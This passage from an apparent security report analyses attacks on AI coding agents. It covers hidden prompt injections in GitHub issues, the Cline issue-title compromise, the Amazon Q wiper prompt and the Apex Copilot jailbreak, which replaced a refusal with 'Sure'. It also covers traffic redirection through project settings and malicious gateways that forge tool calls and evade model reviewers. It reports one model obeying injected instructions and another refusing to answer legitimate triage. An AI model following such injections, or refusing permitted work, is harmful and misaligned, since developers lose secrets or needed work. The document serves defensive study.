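Some of the attackers may have been researchers or bounty hunters looking for flaws to report. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several targets pay rewards for such reports. Few of the accounts looked disposable, and those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. The study still counted such cases because the same services can receive real secrets, so its count covers attempts to misuse agents whether or not the intent was criminal.

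Maintainers rarely removed the attacks. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. The account that had posted the bait issues made seven of the eight deletions, and only one targeted project had taken an attack down. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

### Hidden markers that an outsider could copy

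The 1,519 messages from projects to their own agents are harmless in themselves, but they are easy to imitate. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The earliest claim wins. An outsider could post a similar claim, which might stop any agent from taking the task.

In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a bypassed check or a change being ready to merge. These matter more than the other markers because an outsider who forged one might get a harmful change past review.

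The researchers did not examine whether the projects check who wrote a marker, and they found no attack that copied a marker in use. The fake note to Microsoft's triage agent used a format its author had made up. The danger is therefore unproven, but the number of projects using such messages in new issues and pull requests rose from 11 to 69 between June and September.

### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

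When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it reports one. Suppose only one of 3.3 million items is an attack, and a detector correctly classifies 99.9% of attacks and 99.9% of harmless items. It would probably catch the attack, but it would also raise about 3,300 false alarms.

The census shows the same problem with real data. Of the 5,251 items that reached the human reviewers, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of those (3%). Most of the other 987 were not aimed at agents, and 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, which often use commanding language.

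Those 987 false alarms came from 142.7 million items, a rate of about one in 145,000. But the whole process correctly reported an attack only once in 4.5 million items, so it raised 31 false alarms for every real attack it caught. For half of its reports to be correct while it caught the same attacks, its false alarm rate would have had to fall to one in 4.5 million.

The stronger model had also labelled 11 of the 43 attacks as content overrides, so a filter that blocked only items labelled as attacks would have let about a quarter of the known attacks through.

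Attacks can be far more common on a project that attackers single out. The census includes four attacks on Gemini CLI, the latest in item number 28,901. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so at least one in about 7,200 of them was an attack, more than 400 times the census average. If the false-alarm rate were the same there as elsewhere, most alarms would be real. The rate is probably higher, because a project about coding agents attracts more harmless text addressed to agents, but a warning on such a project still deserves more attention than one on a random repository.

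### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models, but did not establish whether the attacks had worked on their intended targets. Each model received the issue or pull request with a short description of its job, such as triage or code review. It could request four tools, including one for running commands, but the researchers recorded these requests without carrying them out, so the attacks could do no damage. Each model answered once with the hidden text present and once with all HTML comments removed.

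These are the results out of 43 with the hidden text present:

| Model | Carried out at least part of the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, followed the injected instructions in 19% of the attacks. It did so in half of the attempts to forge a verdict and about a fifth of the attempts to steal secrets. A triage agent would be more exposed than the average suggests, because seven of Luna's eight failures were among the 17 attacks on such agents. Maintainers have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for triage because it runs on every new issue.

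Luna had also done the first round of screening for the census, so it had already flagged all 43 attacks as injections. It still carried out eight of them when it was given a different task. A model that can recognise an injection when screening for them may therefore still follow one while doing other work.

Resisting the attacks also had drawbacks. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in about half the runs, which stopped the attack but left the triage or review undone. In six cases it gave no answer even after the researchers removed the hidden text. If an agent labels many issues in one session, a single malicious report could leave the legitimate ones unlabelled. GPT-5.6 Terra kept working and ignored the hidden instructions, but it rarely mentioned them, so a maintainer would usually not learn of the attempt.

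No model carried out an attack once the researchers had removed HTML comments. This result provides little evidence about other attacks, because the census covered only HTML comments in issues and pull requests. The researchers also counted an action as obedience only if the model did not take it without the hidden text.

Luna's 19% is only a rough guide to what would happen in a real project. The 43 attacks include 11 nearly identical bait issues, none of which worked on Luna. Without them, its rate would be 25%. A single answer from each model also cannot show how an attack with several steps would end. The real workflows have their own prompts and protections, and some projects probably still use older models that are easier to mislead.

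### What the census could not see

The number of attacks is a lower bound, because Nakibly and Babo did not search visible text, source code, commit messages or rule files, all of which attackers can use. In laboratory tests by Isbarov and colleagues, models that resisted instructions in a pull request's description often obeyed them in a rule file, so the replay tested the route that models resist best.

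The data excluded private repositories and most comments. GH Archive also stopped recording pull request descriptions in October 2025, so they are missing from then until the complete collection begins in June 2026. An attacker who added instructions to an issue and removed them within seconds, as Adnan Khan did in his attack on Copilot, could also have gone undetected.

The researchers searched issues and pull requests only for HTML comments, so they may have missed attacks that used other methods. They argue that they missed little, because 105 of the 107 README findings used HTML comments. But most of those findings were not attacks, and attackers have more reason than maintainers to try unusual methods. Trail of Bits, for example, used image markup in its attack on Copilot.

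### Cline: an issue title that led to an unauthorised release

The injection with the clearest real consequences targeted Cline, the open-source coding agent. It was in a visible issue title, so it falls outside the census. In December 2025 the project began using an agent based on Claude to triage its issues. According to Cline's own account, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run any command.

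The job's own permissions were fairly narrow. It could read the code but not change it, and it didn't hold the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan, who discovered the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could reach them anyway:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that tells the agent to install a helper package. Installing the package runs the attacker's program.
2. The program fills the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later jobs, with junk. Once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes older entries, and the program puts doctored ones in their place.
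3. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the doctored files, which steal its publishing credentials.
4. The attacker uses the credentials to publish an ordinary release, because the registries accept the same credentials for both versions.

In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted installation every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, but failed. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong access token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

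On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The release was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

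The harm seems to have been limited to unwanted software. Rizwan says nobody took user data and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The second claim is rather generous, given that Zhao and colleagues hijacked OpenClaw with injected text. The attacker could have published malware instead.

The attacker very probably got in through prompt injection. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury searched GH Archive and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained an instruction for Cline's triage agent to install a package. The issue's author apparently copied the method from the public repository where Khan tested his attack. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he never tested it on Cline's own repository.

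A few days after that issue appeared, Cline's nightly job began to fail in a way that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. The evidence linking the issue to the stolen token consists of these traces and their timing. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, partly because the same account had tested another company's automation the day before.

The injection would have achieved much less without the other mistakes. The triage agent didn't need to run commands, the publishing job didn't need a shared cache, and correctly deleting the stolen token would have prevented the release. Rizwan concludes that giving such an agent a command line is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

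### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt delivered by other means

In July 2025 an attacker placed a prompt in the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt contained instructions to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, including stored data and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

Despite that headline, the attacker got in through Amazon's build service, not by misleading a model. Amazon's cloud division explains the theft in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025). The attacker submitted a pull request, and the service automatically ran the code in it. That code found a GitHub access token in the build machine's memory. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes the same route.

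The token had more access than it needed, so the attacker could add code directly to the extension's repository. Amazon's release process then included that code in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 total installations of the extension, but it is unclear how many received this version.

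AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that the code changed nothing in customers' environments. The company revoked the token, withdrew the release and published a clean one. Users may have escaped serious damage only because the attacker made a mistake. The case shows that a prompt can be the destructive part of an attack, but it doesn't show how often a stranger's text misleads an assistant.

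### Attackers who don't need to mislead an agent

Attackers also target ordinary flaws in a project's automation. Nakibly and Babo excluded 30 posts with hidden commands that would run only if a workflow pasted them into its own script, with no AI involved. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a campaign of this type that Radware had described by late October 2026. Someone posted at least 83 such issues, pull requests and comments to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. In two cases, Radware found evidence that the commands had run.

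Stolen accounts have done far more damage. In November 2026 attackers used more than 4,800 of them to find projects they could change, then planted a program that collected credentials, including keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, dates the malicious changes to 10–12 November and counts 8,093 affected repositories. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that at least 1,835 ran the program and lost credentials. The attackers often reversed their changes within minutes, so a maintainer who looked only at the current files could have missed them.

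## What can an attacker do by redirecting the assistant's traffic?

An attacker who intercepts the traffic between a coding assistant and its model service can read the context, copy a credential and change the answers that the client acts on. TLS blocks almost anyone who merely shares a network with the developer, so the attacker usually has to change something on the developer's machine or in the project's files, or take over a server that the client already trusts.

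### What TLS protects

A client that opens a TLS connection checks who is at the other end before it sends anything private:

1. The server presents a certificate, which links its name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a name, has signed the certificate.
2. The client checks that the certificate matches the name it asked for and that the signature comes from an authority it trusts.
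3. The server proves that it holds the secret key belonging to the certificate.
4. The client and server agree on temporary keys that nobody else knows, and use them to encrypt every message and detect any change.

The owner of a café's Wi-Fi can see that a laptop is connected to GitHub and roughly how much data it sends, but cannot read the prompts or the code. If the owner alters a message, the client rejects it. The owner cannot pose as GitHub either, because no trusted authority should issue the café a certificate for GitHub's name.

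TLS confirms only that the client has reached the address in its settings. Anyone who owns a domain name can get a valid certificate for it. If the settings contain an attacker's address, the client will make a properly encrypted connection to the attacker's server, which then decrypts everything the client sends.

### Ways into the path

The simplest way for an attacker to redirect an assistant's traffic is to change the address of the model service. Assistants allow this change because it has legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's documentation, the setting lets Claude Code send requests through a proxy or gateway, which a company might use to track costs. The next section covers the risks of commercial gateways.

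An attacker can also route traffic through a proxy without changing the service's address. An ordinary proxy forwards encrypted traffic but can't read it. A TLS-inspecting proxy reads it by splitting the connection in two, posing as the model service to the client and as the client to the model service. This works only if the client accepts the proxy's certificates, so a company that runs such a proxy adds its own certificate authority to the trusted list on every employee's machine.

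Companies inspect traffic this way to catch malware coming in and confidential data going out. They have good reason to include coding assistants, which regularly send source code to another company. Claude Code can take its list of trusted authorities from the operating system, where companies usually install their own. To intercept the traffic, an attacker would need enough control of the machine to add an authority, or control of the company's proxy, which would give access to the traffic of every developer behind it.

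An attacker who compromises the client can read the text before TLS encrypts it. The people who published unauthorised versions of Amazon Q and Cline's command-line tool could have used them to copy every prompt. An extension in the same editor may not need to intercept traffic. LayerX, a browser security company, built one that could read the credentials Cursor keeps in a local database, and listed the problem as unfixed on 28 April 2026. LayerX's timeline includes a reply, apparently from Cursor, that any program with access to the developer's files could do the same. That is true, but many developers probably install an extension with less thought than a separate program.

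### The Apex case: a user intercepts his own assistant

Nelson's *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot* describes an interception of Copilot's traffic that the security company Apex demonstrated in January 2025. The researchers changed a debugging setting so that Copilot's requests went through their own proxy server. They then asked Copilot for code suggestions and captured the access token it used to reach OpenAI's models. With that token they could use the models without Copilot's restrictions and without paying.

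The requests also contained Copilot's system prompt and earlier prompts and answers. Fufu Shpigelman, the researcher who found the problem, said it was possible to rewrite the system prompt on its way to the model, for example to make Copilot discuss subjects other than code. *Why Securing Prompts Will Never Be Enough*, Apex's account in Cyber Defense Magazine, adds that the researchers could also remove the system prompt.

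Apex did all this to its own Copilot client. The researchers had chosen the setting, owned the proxy and written the prompts, so they learned no other developer's secrets. Such misuse harms the company that provides the models, and GitHub called the finding an "abuse issue". To attack someone else, Apex would have had to change that person's settings without being noticed and pass the requests on to the real service, or the victim would soon have noticed that Copilot had stopped working.

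Users control the software on their own machines, so a more ordinary conclusion than Apex's is that a provider has to enforce its limits on its own servers, not with a system prompt that passes through the user's computer. Apex concluded that AI tools need an independent layer of security, which is the kind of product it sells.

### Reading the context

An attacker who intercepts the traffic can learn about a project before the developer has asked the assistant anything. When Check Point's researchers watched Claude Code's traffic, its first requests seemed to include the project's file names and recent commit messages. A file name like "norway-launch.md" would reveal a shop's plan to open in Norway.

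The requests are also large. In *The Repository That Steals Your API Key*, the developer Jonathan Santilli sent Claude Code the word "hello" and captured a request of 58,774 bytes. Most of that was presumably the system prompt and tool definitions, but the client adds every file it reads during the session. Because it resends the conversation at each step, an interceptor who arrives late can still read what came before.

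### Stealing the credential

Every request has to prove who is paying, so it includes a credential that the interceptor can copy and use elsewhere. In the mildest case, the thief asks the model for a poem and the developer pays for it. What else the thief can do depends on the credential:

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's token in the Apex case | Use OpenAI's models free of charge and without Copilot's restrictions | Not reported |
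| Anthropic API key that belongs to a team's workspace | Run up the bill; read, add and delete the team's shared files | The files in that workspace |
| Claude Code sign-in token | Use the models as the developer, read the account profile, upload files, open new sessions | Cannot create API keys |
| Claude Code automation token | Connect to Anthropic's service | The server refuses access to the account's API keys |

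The API key can therefore expose people who never opened the attacker's project. Anthropic's service did not let users download files they had uploaded to a workspace, but it did let them download files Claude had created. Check Point's researchers used a key to have Claude copy an uploaded file, then downloaded the copy. They had set up the workspace themselves, so no other team lost any data.

### Rewriting the request

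An interceptor who changes the request can steer the model more directly than someone who plants instructions in an issue, because the interceptor can edit the system prompt, the message with the highest priority. Suppose a developer in London asks for a function that displays dates. The interceptor adds a line to the system prompt asking for the American order, and the model writes a function that puts the month before the day.

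An interceptor could forge the conversation history just as easily. It could leave the system prompt alone and insert an earlier exchange in which the developer asked for American dates and the model agreed. Apex's other discovery suggests why this might work. Copilot refused to write harmful code when the researchers put the request in a code file, but it continued when they replaced its refusal with the word "Sure". The researchers did that in their own editor, but an interceptor could make the same kind of change to the model's real answers without the user seeing it.

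### Rewriting the answer

An attacker can interfere more reliably by letting the model answer and then changing the answer. For example, the model writes a date function correctly, the interceptor swaps the day and the month before the code reaches the developer, and the developer sees a plausible mistake. Neither a better model nor a stronger system prompt would prevent this, because the change happens after the model has finished.

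The interceptor can alter a tool call in the same way, for example by replacing a request to run the tests with one to display today's date. The client normally sends the false call back as part of the history, where the model might notice it, but the interceptor can restore the original call before the history reaches the model. The developer and the model would then have different records of the conversation.

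A client that requires the user's approval before running commands will also require it for forged ones, so an interceptor gains most from forging answers when approval is turned off.

There is less evidence for altering answers than for theft. Santilli's test server captured a request and returned an error, and he lists altered answers only as something an attacker could do. It is possible because TLS protects the connection to the interceptor's server but cannot check what the model originally wrote. None of the tests described here measured how often a developer would accept an altered answer.

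### A repository file that changes the address

An outsider can redirect the traffic of someone else's assistant by putting a new address in a project file. This attack combines injection with interception. The attacker plants text in a repository, as in a prompt injection, but the client reads the text as a setting, so the attacker doesn't have to mislead the model.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes such a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852. A project can include a settings file so that everyone on a team uses Claude Code the same way, and this file could set the address Claude Code sends its requests to. The researchers, who work for Check Point, first used this setting to study Claude Code's traffic by sending it through a proxy on their own machine. They noticed that Claude Code sent requests containing their full API key before they had answered whether they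 trusted the folder.

An attacker could therefore publish a useful-looking project with such a file. A developer who downloaded the project and started Claude Code would lose the key before answering the trust prompt, so answering "no" would not protect it. The attacker could also add the file to a pull request with genuine improvements, since reviewers tend to read settings less carefully than code.

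Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by holding back all requests until the user accepts the prompt. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), confirms that Claude Code could leak keys before the prompt appeared. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the flaw affected versions before 2.0.65.

Claude Code had several other flaws that let a project's files take effect before the developer had agreed to trust the project. The same researchers found that a project could approve its own MCP servers, whose start-up commands then ran before anyone could read the trust prompt. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more ways around the prompt, which Anthropic had closed by 16 December 2025. In March 2026, OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, added one that let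 a repository put Claude Code into a more permissive mode without the prompt appearing. An attacker who can run commands has less need to redirect the assistant's traffic, but could still do so to keep reading it after the developer has closed the project.

Other assistants also give project files a lot of power. The security company Adversa AI found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusts the folder. In each, "yes" is the default answer, so the user only has to press Enter once. Until August 2025, an attacker could also have tried to set a proxy through the flaw that let Copilot turn off its own approvals in VS Code.

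### What the fix left open

Asking developers to trust a project folder first doesn't help if the address in its settings file changes afterwards. In July 2026 Backslash Security, which sells protection for AI coding tools, tested six versions of Claude Code released after the fix. Backslash's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) reports that the newest, 2.1.220, still sent the developer's sign-in token to an address in the settings file once the developer had trusted the folder.

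Claude Code records trust by the folder's location and doesn't check whether the settings have changed since. A developer might trust a project in June, download a routine update in July, and send the next request to an address that somebody added in between. Trust also extends to every folder inside a trusted one. On Backslash's test machine the whole home directory was trusted, so Claude Code showed no trust prompt for a project newly downloaded there.

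Check Point Research found the same weakness in Cursor in July 2025. Once a developer had approved an MCP server in a project, an attacker could replace the command that started it, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Backslash says Cursor also has a gap similar to Claude Code's, through the settings file it shares with VS Code.

Claude Code shows no trust prompt in scripted mode, which developers use for automatic jobs. When Backslash ran Claude Code in this mode, in a folder it had never opened before, the token went straight to the test server. Santilli had earlier reported the same behaviour in version 2.1.7. Anthropic told him that it was documented and intended, and that people should use this mode only in folders they trust. Santilli replied that automation is one of the main uses of Claude Code and that few users know a settings file can redirect their traffic.

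Both have a point, but a job that reviews pull requests cannot follow Anthropic's advice if it works on an outsider's version of the files. On GitHub, a job started by a pull request from a fork normally has no access to the key unless the maintainers have chosen the privileged trigger. Without that trigger, the attacker would first have to get the settings file accepted into the project.

Backslash noticed that in scripted mode the client did not send the sign-in token to the attacker if the developer had also set an API key, but could not explain why. According to Anthropic's documentation, scripted mode always uses an API key when there is one, which is probably the reason. Setting a key would then be no protection, because the client would send the key to the attacker instead, and Santilli captured a key this way.

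### Protecting the client's connection

Certificate checks stop the café owner, but not an attacker whose own address is in the settings. A client could accept only the certificates of its maker's servers, which is called pinning. This would block a redirected connection, but also the gateways and inspecting proxies that companies use on purpose. A company that inspects the traffic should guard its proxy as carefully as its code, since the proxy handles both the code and the credentials.

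A trust prompt has to appear before the client applies any of the project's settings, and it should appear again when those settings change. Cursor users have to turn the prompt on, and Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* advises teams to do so and to open unknown projects in a disposable environment. Even a prompt that appears in time is of limited use if it only asks whether the developer trusts the folder, because most people would not take agreeing to that as permission to send their credentials to a new address. Backslash and Santilli both want the client to name the destination and ask about it separately.

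Nobody can answer such a question in an automatic job, so Santilli suggested that Claude Code ignore a project's environment settings there, including the address, unless the person who set up the job has explicitly allowed them. Teams that share an address through the repository would have to add one option to their scripts, which seems a small inconvenience.

Stopping projects from choosing the address would be safer still. Claude Code already restricts some other settings this way. Only administrators can decide how strictly the list of permitted models applies, and the client ignores that setting in a project's files. Project files also cannot choose where Claude Code sends its detailed diagnostic records. The documentation lists no such restriction for the main service address, although a mistake there would do the developer more harm.

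Companies can also look for redirected clients. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a field for custom service addresses to the usage data that Claude Code can report to a company's monitoring system, which should help administrators find machines using an address they did not choose. Blocking connections to unknown servers also helps, but Backslash notes that an attacker may be able to use a server the company already permits.

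The remaining protections limit what a stolen credential can do and where the client sends credentials. Backslash recommends the automation token for automatic jobs because Anthropic's server denies it access to the account's keys, whatever the client requests. The client can also check which host a credential belongs to. In August 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that sent keys for other companies' gateways to Anthropic along with usage statistics. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), credentials now go only to their own host. The bug was in the sending of usage statistics, so the fix may not help a developer whose main service address has changed.

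Short-lived tokens help against a thief who captures one request and tries to use the token the next day. They do little against an interceptor who is still receiving the traffic, because the client sends each new token to the interceptor's server. A developer who suspects a redirect should therefore remove the false address before replacing the token.

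## How risky are third-party gateways between assistant and model?

A developer who uses a third-party gateway places it between the assistant and the model, a position that an interceptor would otherwise have to gain by changing a setting or taking over a server. A trustworthy gateway passes on the model's answers unchanged, but the assistant cannot verify that it has done so.

### Why encryption doesn't help

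Gateways range from large cloud services to people reselling cheap access on online marketplaces. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) lists the usual reasons for using one. A gateway gives access to many companies' models with a single key, often at a lower price, and can switch to another model when one fails. It may also be the only practical option in countries where a provider restricts direct access.

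Like a TLS-inspecting proxy, a gateway ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. It therefore has access to all traffic between them in plain text, including the system prompt, project code, command output and the model's answers.

A gateway needs to read part of a request, such as the model's name, to route it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that users who allow this have not agreed to let the gateway change what their agent does. Current connections don't enforce the difference between these two permissions.

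Traffic may also pass through more than one gateway. In an example Crosley repeats, a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from a wholesaler, who sends the traffic through OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, to the company running the model. All four can read and change the messages, but the developer's settings list only the reseller.

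### What 428 gateways did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for gateways that abuse this position. (They are not the team that tested rule files in Cursor and Copilot.) They bought access to 28 gateways through Taobao, Shopify-hosted shops and the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment. They carried out every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also put their own Amazon cloud credentials and the key to their own cryptocurrency wallet in the traffic as bait.

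| What happened | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call came back with an attacker's command or package in it | 1 | 8 |
| The gateway made such changes only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used the planted cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. The credential counts are probably too low, because copying a credential without using it leaves no trace. The counts also don't identify the thief, since another gateway further along the path could have copied the credential.

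Two gateways in the sample attacked only under certain conditions, so a developer cannot establish that a gateway is safe by trying it out. One began attacking only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without approval on a project written in the Rust or Go programming language. Other gateways in the sample may have had conditions that the researchers' tests never triggered.

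About 2% of these gateways injected code, but the sample does not represent gateways in general. The researchers tested cheap and free gateways, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. They excluded companies' internal gateways and invitation-only ones, and did not test OpenRouter. One of the 28 paid gateways injected code, which is too few to show whether paying makes a developer safer.

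### A smaller test that found no injected code

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose services that had an English interface, took credit cards or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15, which rules out much of the market that Liu and colleagues studied. They asked for ordinary code and setup instructions, screened 3,332 answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and found no confirmed injections.

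This result is compatible with the earlier one. If 2% of all gateways injected code, a random group of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The requests were also single questions, with no credentials to steal and no agent acting on the answers, so a gateway that attacks only unattended agents might not have attacked.

Seven of the ten cheaper gateways and two of the other ten also gave noticeably different results for at least one model on questions that the official versions nearly always answered correctly. In the worst case, a gateway's "Claude Opus 5" got 41% right, while the official version got them all right. The gateway may have substituted a cheaper model, but changed instructions or settings could also lower the score. Substitution would matter for security because models differ widely in how well they resist injection, and a developer who chose a model for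 its resistance might unknowingly be using a weaker one.

Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether these gateways had added hidden text to the requests or just inflated the count.

Four gateways returned tool calls that the request had disabled. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, so a single check can make a gateway look safer or riskier than it is. A client should reject tool calls it has disabled rather than rely on the service not to send them.

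### Honest gateways with dishonest suppliers

A gateway's operator may also unknowingly pass traffic to someone untrustworthy. Liu and colleagues showed how easily this happens by taking that role themselves.

In one study, researchers leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that gateway operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a gateway operator or someone else had picked up the key.

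In the other study, researchers put decoy gateways online, some with known vulnerabilities and some with weak passwords. The decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 internet addresses. Real developers' traffic then began passing through some of them. They handled about two billion tokens, and the researchers could have read 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers.

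In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), Codex was running commands without asking for approval, so the researchers could have run their own program on those developers' machines by changing a single answer. None of the developers had chosen to trust the researchers, and nothing in their settings would have revealed the decoy. Developers who use resold access may be less cautious than others, so the proportion of such sessions could be lower elsewhere.

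### How a gateway changes an answer

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what an agent does with an altered answer. They represent an answer as r = (text, action), where the text is the explanation the developer reads and the action is the tool call the client carries out. A gateway can change either part.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the model replies that it will run the tests first. An attacker wants the agent to install a malicious package:

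| What the gateway does | Answer delivered | Text the developer sees | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (t, a) | "I'll run the tests." | Runs the tests |
| Replaces the answer | (empty, a⁺) | None | Installs the package |
| Appends an action | (t, a followed by a⁺) | "I'll run the tests." | Runs the tests, then installs the package |
| Rewrites the text to match | (t′, a′) | "I'll install a missing package and run the tests." | Installs the package and runs the tests |

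Here t and a are the model's own text and action, a⁺ is the attacker's action, and t′ and a′ are the altered versions. Appending is harder to notice than replacing because the agent still takes the action described in its text. Rewriting the text removes the remaining mismatch between the text and the actions. At a fourth level, the gateway generates a new answer token by token, blending the model's normal predictions with its predictions when told to include the attack.

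The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and bringing in malicious dependencies. They tested each call on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. To keep the model's randomness from affecting the results, they recorded its answers once and replayed them, changing one answer in each run.

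Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any of the four levels. In the main test, the researchers had set all four agents to run commands without asking, which makes the result less surprising.

Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it also blocked nothing. The restriction is an instruction to the model, so it did not stop a forged call that came from elsewhere. Codex and Cursor blocked nothing in their more cautious automatic modes either. Where an agent had a model review its actions, the review requests went through the same gateway, which could tamper with them too.

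Fu and colleagues did not test the mode in which a person approves each command, so the 0% doesn't show that approval is useless. A developer might well question an unexplained installation, but the rewritten text would make that less likely by giving a reason to approve it.

The defence rate stayed at 0% whether Claude Code was connected to either of two DeepSeek models, Kimi-2.7 Code or Qwen3.6-Plus, because the gateway altered the answer after the model had finished. The attack reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 percentage points with the DeepSeek models and about 7.3 with the other two, so a developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would probably not notice it.

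### Passing tests with a hidden weakness

A gateway can also change the code the agent writes without altering its commands. Luo and colleagues built an attack that adds a security weakness to an otherwise correct bug fix, then has the same model rewrite the surrounding text in its usual style. The altered fix can still pass the project's public tests because they check whether the program works, not whether it is secure.

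They tried this on 12 bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, with five models. The security check failed in 69.0% of the altered runs, compared with 10.5% of runs without an attack. The altered fixes passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with roughly 60% without an attack, so some would have attracted attention by failing those tests. The effect was clearer on APPS, a set of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

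A careful reviewer could find such a weakness in the list of changes, but would see it as the model's mistake and might blame the model or the prompt instead of the gateway.

### What the client can check for itself

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without help from the provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log records every request and answer, so that the developer can later work out what passed through a bad gateway. Crosley gives the results:

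| Defence | Rewritten commands | Swapped package names | Attacks with a trigger | False alarms among harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The gate scored perfectly only against attackers who didn't know about it. When the researchers put the harmful file on a permitted site, or had an ordinary-looking command run a script already on the machine, the gate missed every attack. Crosley also notes that the gate needs a list of packages as well as sites. A misspelt package name can lead to an attacker's package on the same trusted registry as the real one.

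Fu and colleagues' allowlist, a similar defence, stopped far fewer attacks. It checked only the sites and packages named in a tool call, and many of their 400 attacks named neither. For example, 123 of them wrote or edited a file. They also tried four models as reviewers, connected directly to the providers so that the gateway could not interfere. These are the shares of malicious calls that each defence blocked:

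| Defence | Answer replaced | Action appended | Text rewritten | Predictions blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
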